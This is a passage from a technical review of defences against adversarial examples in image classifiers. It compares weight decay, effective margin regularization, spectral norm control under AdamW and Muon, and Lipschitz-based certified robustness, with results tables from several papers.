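The small network did much better when Galloway and colleagues swapped randomly chosen pixel values, treating each colour channel separately. It overtook the WideResNet once they swapped about 11% of the values. At 26%, its accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 31.7% for the adversarially trained WideResNet and 15.4% for one with standard training. The small network was also more accurate with weight decay than without it at every level of swapping. However, the swaps were random and not chosen to exploit the network's weaknesses, so this test measures resistance to noise.

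The Jacobian-based saliency map attack uses gradients to find the pixel values that matter most for a chosen wrong class and sets them, two at a time, to full brightness. Galloway and colleagues limited the share of each image's 3,072 values that the attack could change and tried every wrong class for each image. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, so lower figures are better for the defender.

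| Values the attacker may change | Images | WideResNet | Small network with decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 33% | 20% |
| 2% | 10 | 58% | 52% |
| 3% | 10 | 81% | 69% |
| 4% | 10 | 86% | 81% |
| 5% | 10 | 89% | 88% |
| 1% | 100 | 28.4% | 26.9% |

The small network did better in every row, even though Galloway and colleagues included images that a network had misclassified before the attack, which put the less accurate small network at a disadvantage. But most rows are based on ten images. With 100 images, the gap at 1% shrank from 13 points to 1.5, which could easily be due to chance.

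None of these comparisons with the WideResNet isolates the effect of weight decay, because the networks also differ in depth, filter size and training procedure. For example, the small network's first layer combines blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, which may dilute a few changed values even without weight decay.

### Is weight decay the sounder tool?

Galloway and colleagues extended their case for weight decay from linear classifiers to deep networks. They argued that adversarial training protects a network against one kind of perturbation up to a chosen size but can expose it to other kinds, while weight decay "reduces all generalization errors".

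The linear experiments give this argument some support, since the model with L2 decay was reasonably robust to the pixel attack that defeated the FGSM-trained one. On CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues had no network with weight decay as its only defence, so those results show that a small network can benefit from both decay and adversarial training, but not that decay is the better defence.

The claim that decay reduces all errors is also too strong. The version without decay was more accurate under PGD above 16/255. With accuracy near 15%, that reversal matters little in practice, but by the same standard, so does the small network's lead over the WideResNet above 40/255. The WideResNet was ahead at the usual limit of 8/255, where robust accuracy is still well above chance.

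Galloway, Taylor and Moussa reported a similar trade-off for a three-layer CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD and a much stronger penalty of λ = 0.05. Its accuracy was 56% on clean images and about 40% (72% of the clean accuracy) under 50-step PGD at 8/255. The WideResNet reached 45.8% under the same attack. The small network had only 1.5% as many parameters, but its clean accuracy was almost 32 points lower. There was no version without weight decay, so it is unclear how much of the robustness came from PGD training.

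### Deeper and less linear networks

Tanay and Griffin wrote that, in their experience, weight decay helps less as a model becomes more non-linear. They gave no measurements, but their theory suggests a reason. Weight decay limits the gradient of the score at each training image, and so acts on the effective margin. In a strongly non-linear network, this margin can greatly overestimate the distance to the boundary. They were unsure whether this obstacle is fundamental or whether better control of the logits' scale could overcome it.

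The four-layer network was in the favourable, nearly linear regime. PGD-20 lowered its accuracy only slightly more than one-step FGSM did, so the first gradient already pointed in almost the worst direction. The extra steps made a larger difference for the WideResNet.

The results in the previous section show the same trend. Weight decay produced large gains in a network with two hidden layers and small, mixed effects in ResNet-101. But these experiments also differed in dataset, normalization, attack and probably λ, so they do not show that depth caused the difference.

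Deep networks may also fail to train with the decay that helped small ones. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa retrained the WideResNet with 10 to 100 times its original weight decay, which was still less than they used in their three-layer network. Its test accuracy never exceeded 30%. They took this as a reason to start with small models that tolerate strong decay and add capacity gradually.

However, they changed only λ, not the learning rate. Wide residual networks normally use batch normalization, so multiplying λ by 10 to 100 eventually makes the weights turn about 3 to 10 times as far per step, which could prevent training from converging. With a lower learning rate, the WideResNet might have tolerated the stronger decay.

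## The effective margin and what happens when it is penalized directly

Most of the experiments so far report accuracy under attack but not how far weight decay moved the boundary. Liu and Chan measured both. They write that weight decay alone is known not to make networks robust, especially deep ones, and cite Szegedy and colleagues. But Szegedy and colleagues did not vary λ in any network with hidden layers, so Liu and Chan's own sweeps over λ are better evidence. Liu and Chan also tested a regularizer that penalizes the network's slope at the training images instead of the size of its weights.

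### Computing the effective margin

Near almost any image, a ReLU network acts as a linear classifier in which the logit of class j is wⱼ·x + bⱼ, where wⱼ is its gradient with respect to the image. For an image of true class y, Liu and Chan compute the effective margin as the smallest value, over all other classes j, of

(z_y − zⱼ) / ‖w_y − wⱼ‖.

Each fraction is the distance at which class j would overtake class y if the linear piece extended forever. With more than two classes, the nearest boundary may not belong to the class with the second-highest logit. Suppose class B's logit is 1 below class y's and their gradients differ by a vector of length 2, which gives a distance of 0.5. If class C's logit is 3 below and the gradient difference has length 10, the distance is 0.3, so C's boundary is nearer than B's.

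The calculation takes one gradient per class and no search, but it uses only the slope at the image itself. Suppose a network with one input has the score

1 − 0.2x − 5 · ReLU(x − 0.1),

where a positive score means class A. At x = 0 the score is 1 and the slope is −0.2, so the effective margin is 5. Beyond x = 0.1 the score falls much faster and reaches zero at x = 0.29. The estimate is about 17 times too large.

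### Penalizing the slope at the training images

Liu and Chan's effective margin regularization (EMR) adds to the cross-entropy

λ_EMR · (1/B) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖wⱼ(xᵢ)‖²,

where B is the batch size and wⱼ(xᵢ) is the gradient of logit j at training image i. In a linear classifier these gradients are the weight vectors themselves, so EMR is ordinary weight decay. In the running example both penalize 5 + 10 = 15. EMR therefore carries the linear penalty over to deep networks by applying it to the linear classifier that the network forms around each training image.

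In a deep network, moving scale from one layer to another changes the weight decay penalty but not EMR, which depends only on the function the network computes. EMR also grows much faster with the weights. In a five-layer network without biases, doubling every weight multiplies the weight decay penalty by 4 and EMR by 4⁵ = 1,024. But EMR does not penalize steep slopes between the training images, whereas weight decay always acts on every weight.

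EMR penalizes the gradient of each logit rather than the effective margin, so scaling down all the logits lowers the penalty without changing the effective margin. But smaller logits raise the cross-entropy, so training has to reach a given logit margin with the smallest gradients possible, which means a larger effective margin. Only the differences between the logits' gradients affect the margin, but a small penalty guarantees that these differences are small too, because for K classes the sum of the squared gradient norms is at least 1/K times the sum of the squared norms of the differences over all pairs of classes.

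### Margins and robustness at different values of λ

Liu and Chan first trained networks with weight decay alone. For MNIST, they trained a fully connected network (MLP) with four hidden layers of 1,024 units for 50 epochs. For CIFAR-10, they trained a convolutional network (CNN) with four convolutional layers for 100 epochs. Neither has residual connections or normalization layers. They attacked the MNIST network using PGD-20 with an L∞ limit of 0.1, and the CIFAR-10 network using PGD-10 with a limit of 0.031, about 8/255. Accuracies are percentages, and the margins are means on test images.

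| Network | λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Effective margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 0.0001 | 98.33 | 4.69 | 0.79 |
| MLP, MNIST | 0.001 | 98.41 | 24.41 | 1.12 |
| MLP, MNIST | 0.01 | 96.54 | 48.41 | 1.31 |
| MLP, MNIST | 0.1 | 77.88 | 34.06 | 1.02 |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 83.00 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 82.10 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 55.77 | 4.19 | 0.41 |

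On MNIST, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased accuracy under attack tenfold and reduced clean accuracy by less than two points. Large logits can make PGD fail, but that would make the networks with weak decay look more robust, so it cannot explain the gain. This is good evidence that weight decay can make a five-layer network more robust. However, the perturbation limit of 0.1 is mild, a third of the 0.3 that Croce and Hein used for MNIST, and the attack still succeeded on half the images at the best λ. At λ = 0.1, the network no longer fitted the data well, and both the margin and the robustness dropped.

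The same sweep on CIFAR-10 gave almost no protection. The margin rose by 30% between λ = 0.0001 and 0.001, yet accuracy under attack stayed below 1%. At λ = 0.01, accuracy under attack reached 4.19%, but clean accuracy fell by 26 points.

The CNN's margins were too small, ranging from 0.23 to 0.41. An L2 margin of 1.74 guarantees safety at an L∞ limit of 8/255, though a smaller margin can be enough. If the score is linear and equally sensitive to k pixel values and to no others, the margin needed is 0.0314 × √k, so an image with a margin of 0.41 is safe if k is at most 170 out of 3,072. If the sensitivities follow a normal distribution instead, the image needs a margin of about 1.4.

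Trained networks can still classify many images correctly under attack when their mean margin is below the sufficient distance. On MNIST that distance is 2.8 for a limit of 0.1, but the MLP with a mean margin of 1.31 kept 48% accuracy. An adversarially trained version of the CNN had a mean margin of 1.09 at λ = 0.001, and the attack failed on 54% of the images that it classified correctly.

### Large-margin softmax, EMR and adversarial training

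Liu and Chan compared weight decay with a loss designed to produce large margins. In a network's last layer, a logit is the product of the lengths of a weight vector and a feature vector and the cosine of the angle θ between them. *Large-Margin Softmax Loss for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2016) replaces cos θ with cos(mθ) for the true class, where m is a whole number, and continues the curve downward at larger angles so that it always falls as θ grows. If two classes have weight vectors of equal length, the true class has the larger logit only when the feature vector's angle to the true class's weight vector is less than 1/m of its angle to the other class's. In the ideal case, this leaves a gap between the classes of (m − 1)/(m + 1) times the angle between their weight vectors, or 60% of it for m = 4.

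This gap is in feature space, so a small change to the image can still move the features across it if the earlier layers are very sensitive to the image. The loss also depends on the scale of the weights and features, so training can lower the loss by enlarging them, as with ordinary cross-entropy.

The table gives the most robust large-margin softmax result on MNIST, along with results for EMR and adversarial training. All of these networks also used weight decay, with the λ shown.

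| Network | Training | λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Effective margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Large-margin softmax, m = 4 | 0.01 | 98.00 | 60.59 | 1.91 |
| MLP | EMR | 0.001 | 97.50 | 87.56 | 2.24 |
| MLP | Adversarial | 0.001 | 98.68 | 92.62 | 2.34 |
| MLP | Adversarial with EMR | 0.001 | 98.68 | 92.78 | 2.42 |
| CNN | EMR | 0.0005 | 69.78 | 16.37 | 0.70 |
| CNN | Adversarial | 0.0001 | 63.59 | 32.58 | 1.03 |
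| CNN | Adversarial with EMR | 0.0005 | 62.79 | 33.41 | 1.08 |

EMR was far more effective than weight decay. At λ = 0.001, adding it to the MLP's standard training raised accuracy under attack from 24% to 88%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 16% under attack and 70% on clean images, both higher than with the strongest weight decay. Penalizing the slope at the images therefore gives much more protection for the same loss of accuracy than penalizing the weights. Liu and Chan still needed some weight decay for good results, and suggest that weight decay controls the network's overall complexity while EMR controls its local slopes.

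Under adversarial training, EMR added little. Liu and Chan could train the CNN with large-margin softmax only at m = 1, which is identical to ordinary softmax, so their finding that the method does not help the CNN compares one loss with itself. Runs with these two nominally different losses still differed by up to 0.7 points under standard training and 0.4 under adversarial training. EMR's advantage over the better of the adversarially trained runs with nominal large-margin softmax, which reached 32.96%, is 0.45 points. That is close to the difference between equivalent runs, so it could be chance.

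### How far to trust the measured margins

An MLP trained with large-margin softmax at λ = 0.1 had a clean accuracy of only 17.83%, but its mean effective margin on test images was 3.21, the largest in the comparison. Liu and Chan plotted margins only for correctly classified images, and the means in their tables seem to exclude misclassified images too, since those have negative margins. If so, 3.21 is the average over fewer than a fifth of the test images, and misclassifying difficult images can raise the mean by removing them from it.

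Giving every misclassified image a margin of zero removes this advantage, and the failed network's mean drops to 0.57. For the CNN with weight decay, the means become 0.19, 0.25 and 0.23 as λ rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The apparent gain from 0.30 to 0.41 in the sweep disappears, so it may come entirely from which images are averaged. On MNIST, the rise up to λ = 0.01 remains because clean accuracy barely changed.

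The margins on training images are harder to interpret. The MLP trained with EMR had a mean margin of 4.41 on training images but 2.24 on test images. A network can apparently satisfy the penalty by becoming flat around the images it is applied to, and only part of that flatness carries over to new images. Under adversarial training, adding EMR raised the training margin from 1.21 to 3.83, while the test margin rose by 0.08 and accuracy under attack by 0.16 points. Oddly, adversarial training alone also gave larger margins on test images (2.34) than on training images (1.21). This would make sense if Liu and Chan measured the training margins on perturbed images, but they do not say that they did.

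Even on test images, a network with larger margins is not always more robust. An adversarially trained MLP with λ = 0.0001 had a smaller mean margin than the EMR network (2.13 against 2.24) but higher accuracy under attack (92.24% against 87.56%). This may be partly because the attack is an L∞ attack while the margin is an L2 distance. The rest may be due to estimating the margin locally. EMR lowers the slope exactly where Liu and Chan measure it, and as the one-input network showed, a network can have a small slope at the image and a steep drop nearby. Accuracy under attack is therefore better evidence for EMR than its margins are.

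That evidence comes only from PGD with 10 or 20 steps, and Liu and Chan did not run AutoAttack on the MLP or the CNN. More PGD steps would not have been a substitute, because PGD can overestimate robustness even with 50 steps. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with a fast form of adversarial training had 51.31% accuracy under PGD-50 but 42.43% under AutoAttack. If PGD overestimated EMR's accuracy by a similar nine points, EMR would still be well ahead of weight decay on MNIST, but its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would be less than half the reported figure.

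### An approximation for large networks

Computing a gradient for every class at every step is too slow for large networks with many classes. Liu and Chan therefore take a weighted average of the logits and penalize the squared length of its gradient,

‖∇ₓ Σⱼ pⱼzⱼ‖².

The weights pⱼ are the softmax probabilities of the logits divided by a temperature t, and training treats them as constants. A low t puts nearly all the weight on the predicted class, and a high t weights all classes almost equally. In networks with batch normalization, Liu and Chan compute the penalty with the stored averages, because batch statistics would make each image's gradient depend on the other images in the batch.

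The experiments used WideResNet-34-10, a wide residual network with 34 layers, and always combined the approximation with some form of adversarial training. TRADES trains on clean images and penalizes differences between the predictions for an image and its perturbed copy. MAIL gives more weight to images with small probability margins, and MART treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones. Hypersphere embedding normalizes the features and the last layer's weights, so that only the angles between them affect the loss. Input-gradient regularization penalizes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. All the attacks limited the perturbation to an L∞ norm of about 8/255.

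| Training | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 87.35 | 52.30 | 50.31 |
| Adversarial + input-gradient regularization | 87.49 | 52.42 | 50.42 |
| Adversarial + hypersphere embedding | 84.53 | 59.80 | 51.88 |
| Adversarial + EMR | 85.74 | 54.62 | 52.20 |
| TRADES | 82.95 | 56.17 | 52.19 |
| TRADES + input-gradient regularization | 84.18 | 55.90 | 52.41 |
| TRADES + hypersphere embedding | 79.61 | 57.99 | 51.49 |
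| TRADES + EMR | 83.03 | 56.89 | 52.73 |
| Adversarial + MAIL | 86.96 | 54.53 | 45.07 |
| Adversarial + MAIL + EMR | 87.33 | 56.00 | 46.25 |
| TRADES + MAIL | 84.82 | 54.69 | 51.97 |
| TRADES + MAIL + EMR | 85.37 | 56.21 | 53.29 |
| MART | 83.62 | 56.43 | 51.40 |
| MART + EMR | 83.55 | 57.43 | 52.16 |

EMR raised accuracy under AutoAttack in all five pairings, by between 0.5 and 1.9 points. Chance is unlikely to explain all five gains, although Liu and Chan report only one figure per method. Judged by PGD-100 alone, hypersphere embedding would look far better than EMR, but its accuracy fell by almost eight points under AutoAttack. On ResNet-18, EMR's gains were smaller, from 46.90% to 47.94% with plain adversarial training and from 48.56% to 48.86% with TRADES. EMR made each step of adversarial training about 31% slower.

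The largest gain, from 50.31% to 52.20%, has the least clear cause because the two networks used different weight decay, λ = 0.001 for adversarial training alone and 0.0005 with EMR. Liu and Chan searched λ from 0.0002 to 0.001 for the baseline so that weak decay would not put it at a disadvantage. But they chose the largest value they tried, so an even larger one might have done better.

The temperature in that experiment was also 40, which makes the weights nearly equal. If the true logit is 5 above nine equal ones, its weight is 11.2% and each of the others has 9.9%. The penalty then falls mainly on the gradient of the average logit, which doesn't affect the prediction. In the running example, subtracting the average logit from both logits gives weight vectors of (1.5, 2) and (−1.5, −2) and leaves the decision boundary the same. The exact EMR penalty is then 12.5, but the approximation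 with equal weights is zero, and it stays zero if both vectors are multiplied by a hundred. Weight decay alone also tends to flatten the average logit, because it shrinks the average of the last layer's weight vectors, which the cross-entropy never changes.

Once the average logit is flat, the weights of 11.2% and 9.9% leave a penalty of only about 0.00017 times the squared gradient of the true logit. It is therefore doubtful that larger effective margins caused the 1.9-point gain, and Liu and Chan do not report margins for this network. They found that high temperatures generally worked better with plain adversarial training, but they explain this only in part, by noting that the approximation also makes the gradients of different classes less alike.

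The other pairings used a temperature of 1, which gives the predicted class much more weight. The two with MAIL also kept λ fixed at 0.0002, and EMR gained 1.2 and 1.3 points in them while slightly raising clean accuracy. With TRADES, where λ was 0.0005 in both networks, EMR gained 0.54 points, or 54 of the 10,000 test images. These small gains are better evidence for EMR. For MART, Liu and Chan tested a network released by MART's developers instead of training their own baseline.

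### Penalizing the gradient of the loss

Input-gradient regularization looks almost the same as EMR, but it penalizes the gradient of the loss, which is small wherever the network is confident. For two classes, the length of that gradient is the probability of the wrong class times the length of the difference between the logits' gradients. In the running example this is 0.269 × 5 = 1.34. Multiplying the weights by four gives 0.018 × 20 = 0.36, so the penalty falls even though the boundary has not moved, whereas EMR would rise sixteenfold. This weakness may be why input-gradient regularization barely changed Liu and Chan's results.

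A penalty on the loss gradient can nevertheless bring a large network close to the robustness of adversarial training, without any attacks during training. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, penalized the gradient's L1 norm, the dual norm for an L∞ attack, using only unmodified ImageNet photographs. They started from a pretrained Swin Transformer, an image classifier with smooth activations instead of ReLUs. It reached 51.58% accuracy at 4/255 under AutoAttack, a strong test, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training and zero for standard training. Each training step took 63% as long as a step of adversarial training.

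The activation function decided whether this worked. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained three versions of ResNet-50 with the same recipe.

| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 31.60 |
| GELU (smooth) | 60.34 | 30.00 | 32.64 |
| SiLU (smooth) | 61.84 | 30.58 | 33.40 |

They explain that the gradient of a ReLU network is not differentiable, so gradient descent on a gradient penalty may fail. In the one-input network, for example, the slope at x = 0 does not change as the kink moves from 0.1 toward 0.01, so the penalty does nothing to keep the kink away. A smooth activation spreads the kink into a gradual bend, and the slope at x = 0 changes as the bend approaches. EMR might therefore be more effective on CIFAR-10 with a smooth activation, but Liu and Chan tested it only on ReLU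 networks.

Properties other than a small slope also help. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a Swin Transformer to align its logit gradients with the edges in each photograph, without penalizing the gradients' length, and it reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Measuring the distance with an attack

Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) avoids the linear estimate. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) argued in *MMA Training* that methods relying on slopes at the data points are often too local to estimate the margin well and had not achieved strong robustness. For each correctly classified image, MMA runs PGD to find a promising direction, then searches along it for the point where the prediction changes. Training lowers the loss at that point, pushing the boundary outward until its distance from the image exceeds a chosen maximum. Because the search finds a real adversarial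 example, the distance to it can only overestimate the input margin, whereas the effective margin can be too large or too small.

Adversarial training with a fixed ε lowers the worst loss within ε of each image. By the same analysis, this raises a lower bound on the image's margin if the image is already farther than ε from the boundary. If the image is closer, training raises only an upper bound, and the margin itself may shrink. Ding and colleagues concluded that each image should have its own ε.

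In Ding and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, MMA gave better results than fixed-ε training over a range of attack sizes. One MMA network had 47.18% accuracy at 8/255 and 18.91% at 16/255, while a network adversarially trained at 8/255 had 46.47% and 12.33%. These tests combined many PGD runs with attacks transferred from other networks, but missed some adversarial examples. Under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured 41.44% for the MMA network at 8/255, below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' network, so a more direct measure of the margin did not by itself produce a more robust network. Liu and Chan left MMA out of their comparison because of the AutoAttack result.

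Later work uses margins to find vulnerable images rather than to train networks. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) proposes the logit margin as a stand-in for the input margin in robustly trained networks. This works if a network is "margin consistent", meaning that the images closest to the boundary in input space are also the closest in feature space. The logit margin can then rank images by vulnerability within one network, without running an attack or computing a gradient. It cannot compare networks trained with different weight decay, because their logits have different scales.

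## Which norm weight decay limits, and how the optimizer decides it

Effective margin regularization limits a network's slope only at the training images. Limiting every layer's spectral norm would limit the slope everywhere, because the product of these norms bounds the Lipschitz constant. Weight decay applied as an L2 penalty acts on the Frobenius norm instead, while the norm that decoupled weight decay caps depends on how the optimizer scales its steps.

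### Two matrices with the same penalty

Two layers with 256 inputs and 256 outputs have the same L2 penalty if one uses the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the other has 1/16 in every entry. The squared entries add up to 256 in both.

| Matrix | Frobenius norm | Largest entry | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/16 in every entry | 16 | 0.0625 | 16 |

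The identity matrix leaves the length of every perturbation unchanged. The constant matrix makes a perturbation that changes all 256 inputs equally 16 times as long, and removes any perturbation whose entries add up to zero. Three constant layers in a row can therefore make a perturbation 4,096 times as long.

### The cap that decay puts on the weights

Suppose an optimizer moves the weights by αΔ at each step, where α is the learning rate and Δ never has a norm above 1. With decoupled decay in the AdamW convention, the update is

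w ← (1 − αλ)w − αΔ.

The new norm is then at most (1 − αλ)‖w‖ + α. Subtracting 1/λ from both sides gives

‖w_new‖ − 1/λ ≤ (1 − αλ)(‖w‖ − 1/λ).

Any excess over 1/λ therefore shrinks by at least the factor 1 − αλ per step, and a norm that starts below 1/λ stays below it. With λ = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the cap is 10, so a norm of 30 has an excess of 20, which at least halves about every 6,900 steps. Xie and Li (2024) proved this in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* for any norm and any loss, provided αλ is below 1. The proof requires the optimizer's steps to have limited size in the chosen norm, so the optimizer determines which norm the cap applies to.

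For AdamW, the relevant norm is the largest absolute value of any weight. Because Adam rescales each weight's step, a steady gradient of any size moves every weight by about the learning rate α. A single step can be larger. With Adam's usual settings, a sudden gradient after many near-zero gradients moves a weight by about 3.2α, so Xie and Li had to bound the average step instead. They proved that if AdamW converges when training on the full dataset at every step, it reaches a KKT point of the loss minimization problem in which no weight may exceed 1/λ in absolute value. The proof requires that the learning rate never increase and that its sum over all steps grow without limit.

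A cap on single entries only weakly limits how much a matrix can amplify its input. At λ = 0.1, it allows a 256 × 256 matrix with 10 in every entry, whose spectral norm is 2,560. A matrix with smaller entries can even have the larger spectral norm, as the constant matrix does compared with the other matrix in the table.

Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, caps the spectral norm itself when used with weight decay. It takes a layer's averaged gradient, keeps the singular directions and sets all the singular values to about 1, so each step has a spectral norm of about α. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) shows that Muon with decoupled decay minimizes the loss subject to a spectral norm of at most 1/λ for each matrix. Under conditions on the learning rate and the noise, the weights converge to a KKT point of this constrained problem. Muon computes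 its steps with a polynomial approximation, so the cap is exact only if the polynomial never produces singular values above 1.

Plain SGD has no such cap because its step scales with the gradient, which can have any size. If gradients never had a norm above G, the same argument would give a cap of G/λ, but nobody knows G before training, and a layer's gradient grows with the weights of the other layers. The L2 penalty still restrains the weights, because gradient descent on the full dataset with small enough steps never raises the penalized loss. The penalty can therefore grow by no more than the initial unpenalized loss, which is about ln 10 ≈ 2.3 for ten classes. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² and λ = 0.0005, the squared norm of all the weights can rise by at most about 9,200. This limits the Frobenius norm, but a single direction in a single layer could account for most of the increase.

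Even Muon's cap gives a weak guarantee in a deep network. With λ = 0.1, each layer's spectral norm ends at or below 10, so the product over six layers is at most 10⁶. A bound of 10 for the whole network would require a cap of 1.47 per layer, or λ = 0.68. The true norms may be far below the cap, because they reach it only if the updates keep pushing in the same direction.

### Ways to limit the spectral norm directly

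Weight decay multiplies all of a matrix's singular values by the same factor, so it can't lower the largest without lowering the rest. Other methods change the singular values differently. For a matrix that starts with singular values 2 and 0.5, the table shows the smaller one after each method has reduced the larger one to 1.

| Method | Smaller singular value afterwards |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.25 |
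| Spectral normalization | 0.25 |
| Nuclear norm penalty | 0 |
| Spectral norm regularization | 0.5 |
| Spectral capping | 0.5 |
| Parseval regularization | 1 |

Spectral normalization divides the matrix by its spectral norm. Like weight decay, this rescales the whole matrix, but it sets the spectral norm to exactly 1, while weight decay keeps shrinking the matrix unless the loss gradient offsets it. Spectral norm regularization, which Yoshida and Miyato proposed in 2017, penalizes only the largest singular value and does not guarantee any particular limit. Spectral capping lowers every singular value above a chosen limit to that limit.

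The nuclear norm penalty subtracts the same amount from each singular value, so small ones disappear first. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) uses this penalty in place of the squared Frobenius norm and finds that it makes language models easier to compress and reduces memorization of wrong labels. Neither result concerns adversarial attacks. In Barsbey and colleagues' experiments, a nuclear norm penalty at a fixed Frobenius norm made networks easier to attack.

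Parseval networks add the penalty (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖² for each weight matrix W, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The penalty is zero only when all singular values of W equal 1, which means the layer preserves lengths. A gradient step on the penalty with learning rate ½ changes a singular value σ to (1 + β)σ − βσ³. With β = ½, three steps raise a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. During training, these steps compete with the steps that lower the loss, so the matrices end up only close to orthogonal. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the Lipschitz constant is then no longer strictly limited.

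### How weight decay compares under AdamW and Muon

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) compared weight decay with spectral methods by training 1,600 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers on Shakespeare's text. They recorded each network's validation loss and an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant.

Both weight decay and spectral normalization reached a lower loss and a smaller bound with Muon than with AdamW. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that the cap of 1/λ may explain this. With AdamW, only what they call the spectral hammer was competitive. This method resets the largest singular value to a fixed number after each step. It suits Adam, whose steps tend to enlarge only a few singular values, but it gives no guarantee because several may grow in the same step.

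Under Muon, too, some methods were better choices than weight decay. In a three-layer network with 256 hidden units per layer, spectral normalization and two versions of spectral capping gave lower Lipschitz bounds than weight decay, with accuracy within one percentage point of it. The remaining methods came within four points of its accuracy.

Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness on one pair of CIFAR-10 networks, each with about 45% clean accuracy. The network trained with AdamW and weight decay had a Lipschitz bound of 7,618.8, while the one trained with Muon and spectral capping had a bound of 15.2. On 2,000 test images, the Muon network kept more of its accuracy as the attack's L2 limit grew. Its average probability for the true class was lower on clean images but fell more slowly.

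Those bounds compare root-mean-square changes instead of L2 lengths. With ten logits and 3,072 inputs, multiplying them by √(10/3,072) gives L2 Lipschitz bounds of about 435 and 0.87. The ratio of 500 overstates the difference in protection, because the constrained network is less confident and so has smaller logit margins. The two networks differ in both optimizer and constraint, so the test does not isolate the effect of either. It also does not show what weight decay does under Muon.

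In a larger test, they trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text. Standard attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine words, has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies its input by itself. They rescaled it, replaced residual sums with weighted averages and removed the normalization layers. They measured accuracy as the share of next tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model predicted correctly.

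| Limit on each matrix | Method | Training tokens | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spectral normalization | 0.7 billion | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | Spectral capping (soft) | 0.7 billion | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 8 | Spectral normalization | 0.7 billion | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% |
| 16 | Spectral normalization | 2.8 billion | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| None | Standard transformer | 0.7 billion | None | 39.4% |

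Matching the standard model took four times as much text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to guarantee anything. The bound is also far above what happens in practice. On one batch, the largest internal value was 160 in the constrained model and 148,480 in the standard one. The constraints kept these values small, but Newhouse and colleagues did not test the transformers against adversarial attacks, so the benefit they observed there is stable training.

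### Work from 2026

Several later papers found that spectral norms can grow large under Muon. *Musec* (2026) reports norms of 300 to 400 in one language model run, while limiting the singular values of the steps kept the norms below 10. Under Muon's cap, a norm can reach 400 only if λ is at most 0.0025 or if the steps have a spectral norm above α. *Muown* (2026) traces the growth in a 500-million-parameter model to the largest row of each matrix. Freezing row lengths at their starting values removed the steady rise.

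*Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026) extends the cap to other optimizers. It proves that combining decoupled weight decay with a limit on the singular values of each step amounts to minimizing a regularized loss under a limit on the weights' spectral norm. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) instead returns each hidden matrix to a fixed spectral norm during training. These four papers are about training language models reliably, not adversarial attacks.

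*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) does test robustness, comparing Muon with SGD, AdamW and a fourth optimizer. Muon improved robustness much more than AdamW did, but it was only competitive with SGD and fell behind SGD on vision transformers. SGD has no cap of 1/λ, so the cap cannot be necessary for robustness. The paper also notes that Muon does not always produce smaller spectral norms than SGD.

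### From a Lipschitz bound to a certified radius

If a network's Lipschitz constant is at most K, the guaranteed distance introduced earlier, also called a certified radius, is

logit margin / (√2 · K).

A perturbation δ moves the logit vector by at most K‖δ‖, so the gap between two logits shrinks by at most √2K‖δ‖, with the largest change when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. The guarantee holds against every attack, including those not yet invented, and once K is known, computing it takes a single pass through the network. But the guaranteed radius can be too small to be useful. In the six-layer network with K = 10⁶, a logit margin of 10 gives a radius of 0.000007, hundreds of times smaller than one brightness step in one pixel.

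Networks need to be trained for a useful radius. Lipschitz-margin training, which Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama introduced in 2018, builds the required margin into the loss. In one version that Brau and colleagues describe, training subtracts √2 · K · ε from the true class's logit before computing the cross-entropy. The loss is then small only when the logit margin is well above the value that certifies a radius of ε. Scaling up the last layer's weights no longer helps an example whose margin is below that value, because doubling the weights doubles both the margin and the amount subtracted.

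Most current work fixes K at 1 by construction. If no layer lengthens a perturbation, neither does the network, so it is enough to keep each layer's spectral norm at or below 1. Orthogonal matrices meet this condition and preserve every length. One way to obtain them is to train an unrestricted matrix θ and use the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ as the layer's weights. For a 2 × 2 matrix, this always gives a rotation, and training adjusts the angle. ReLUs never lengthen a perturbation, but they can shorten it, and repeated shortening makes large margins harder to reach. Many of these networks therefore use activations that preserve more of the signal, such as sorting the units' values in small groups.

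### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and its cost

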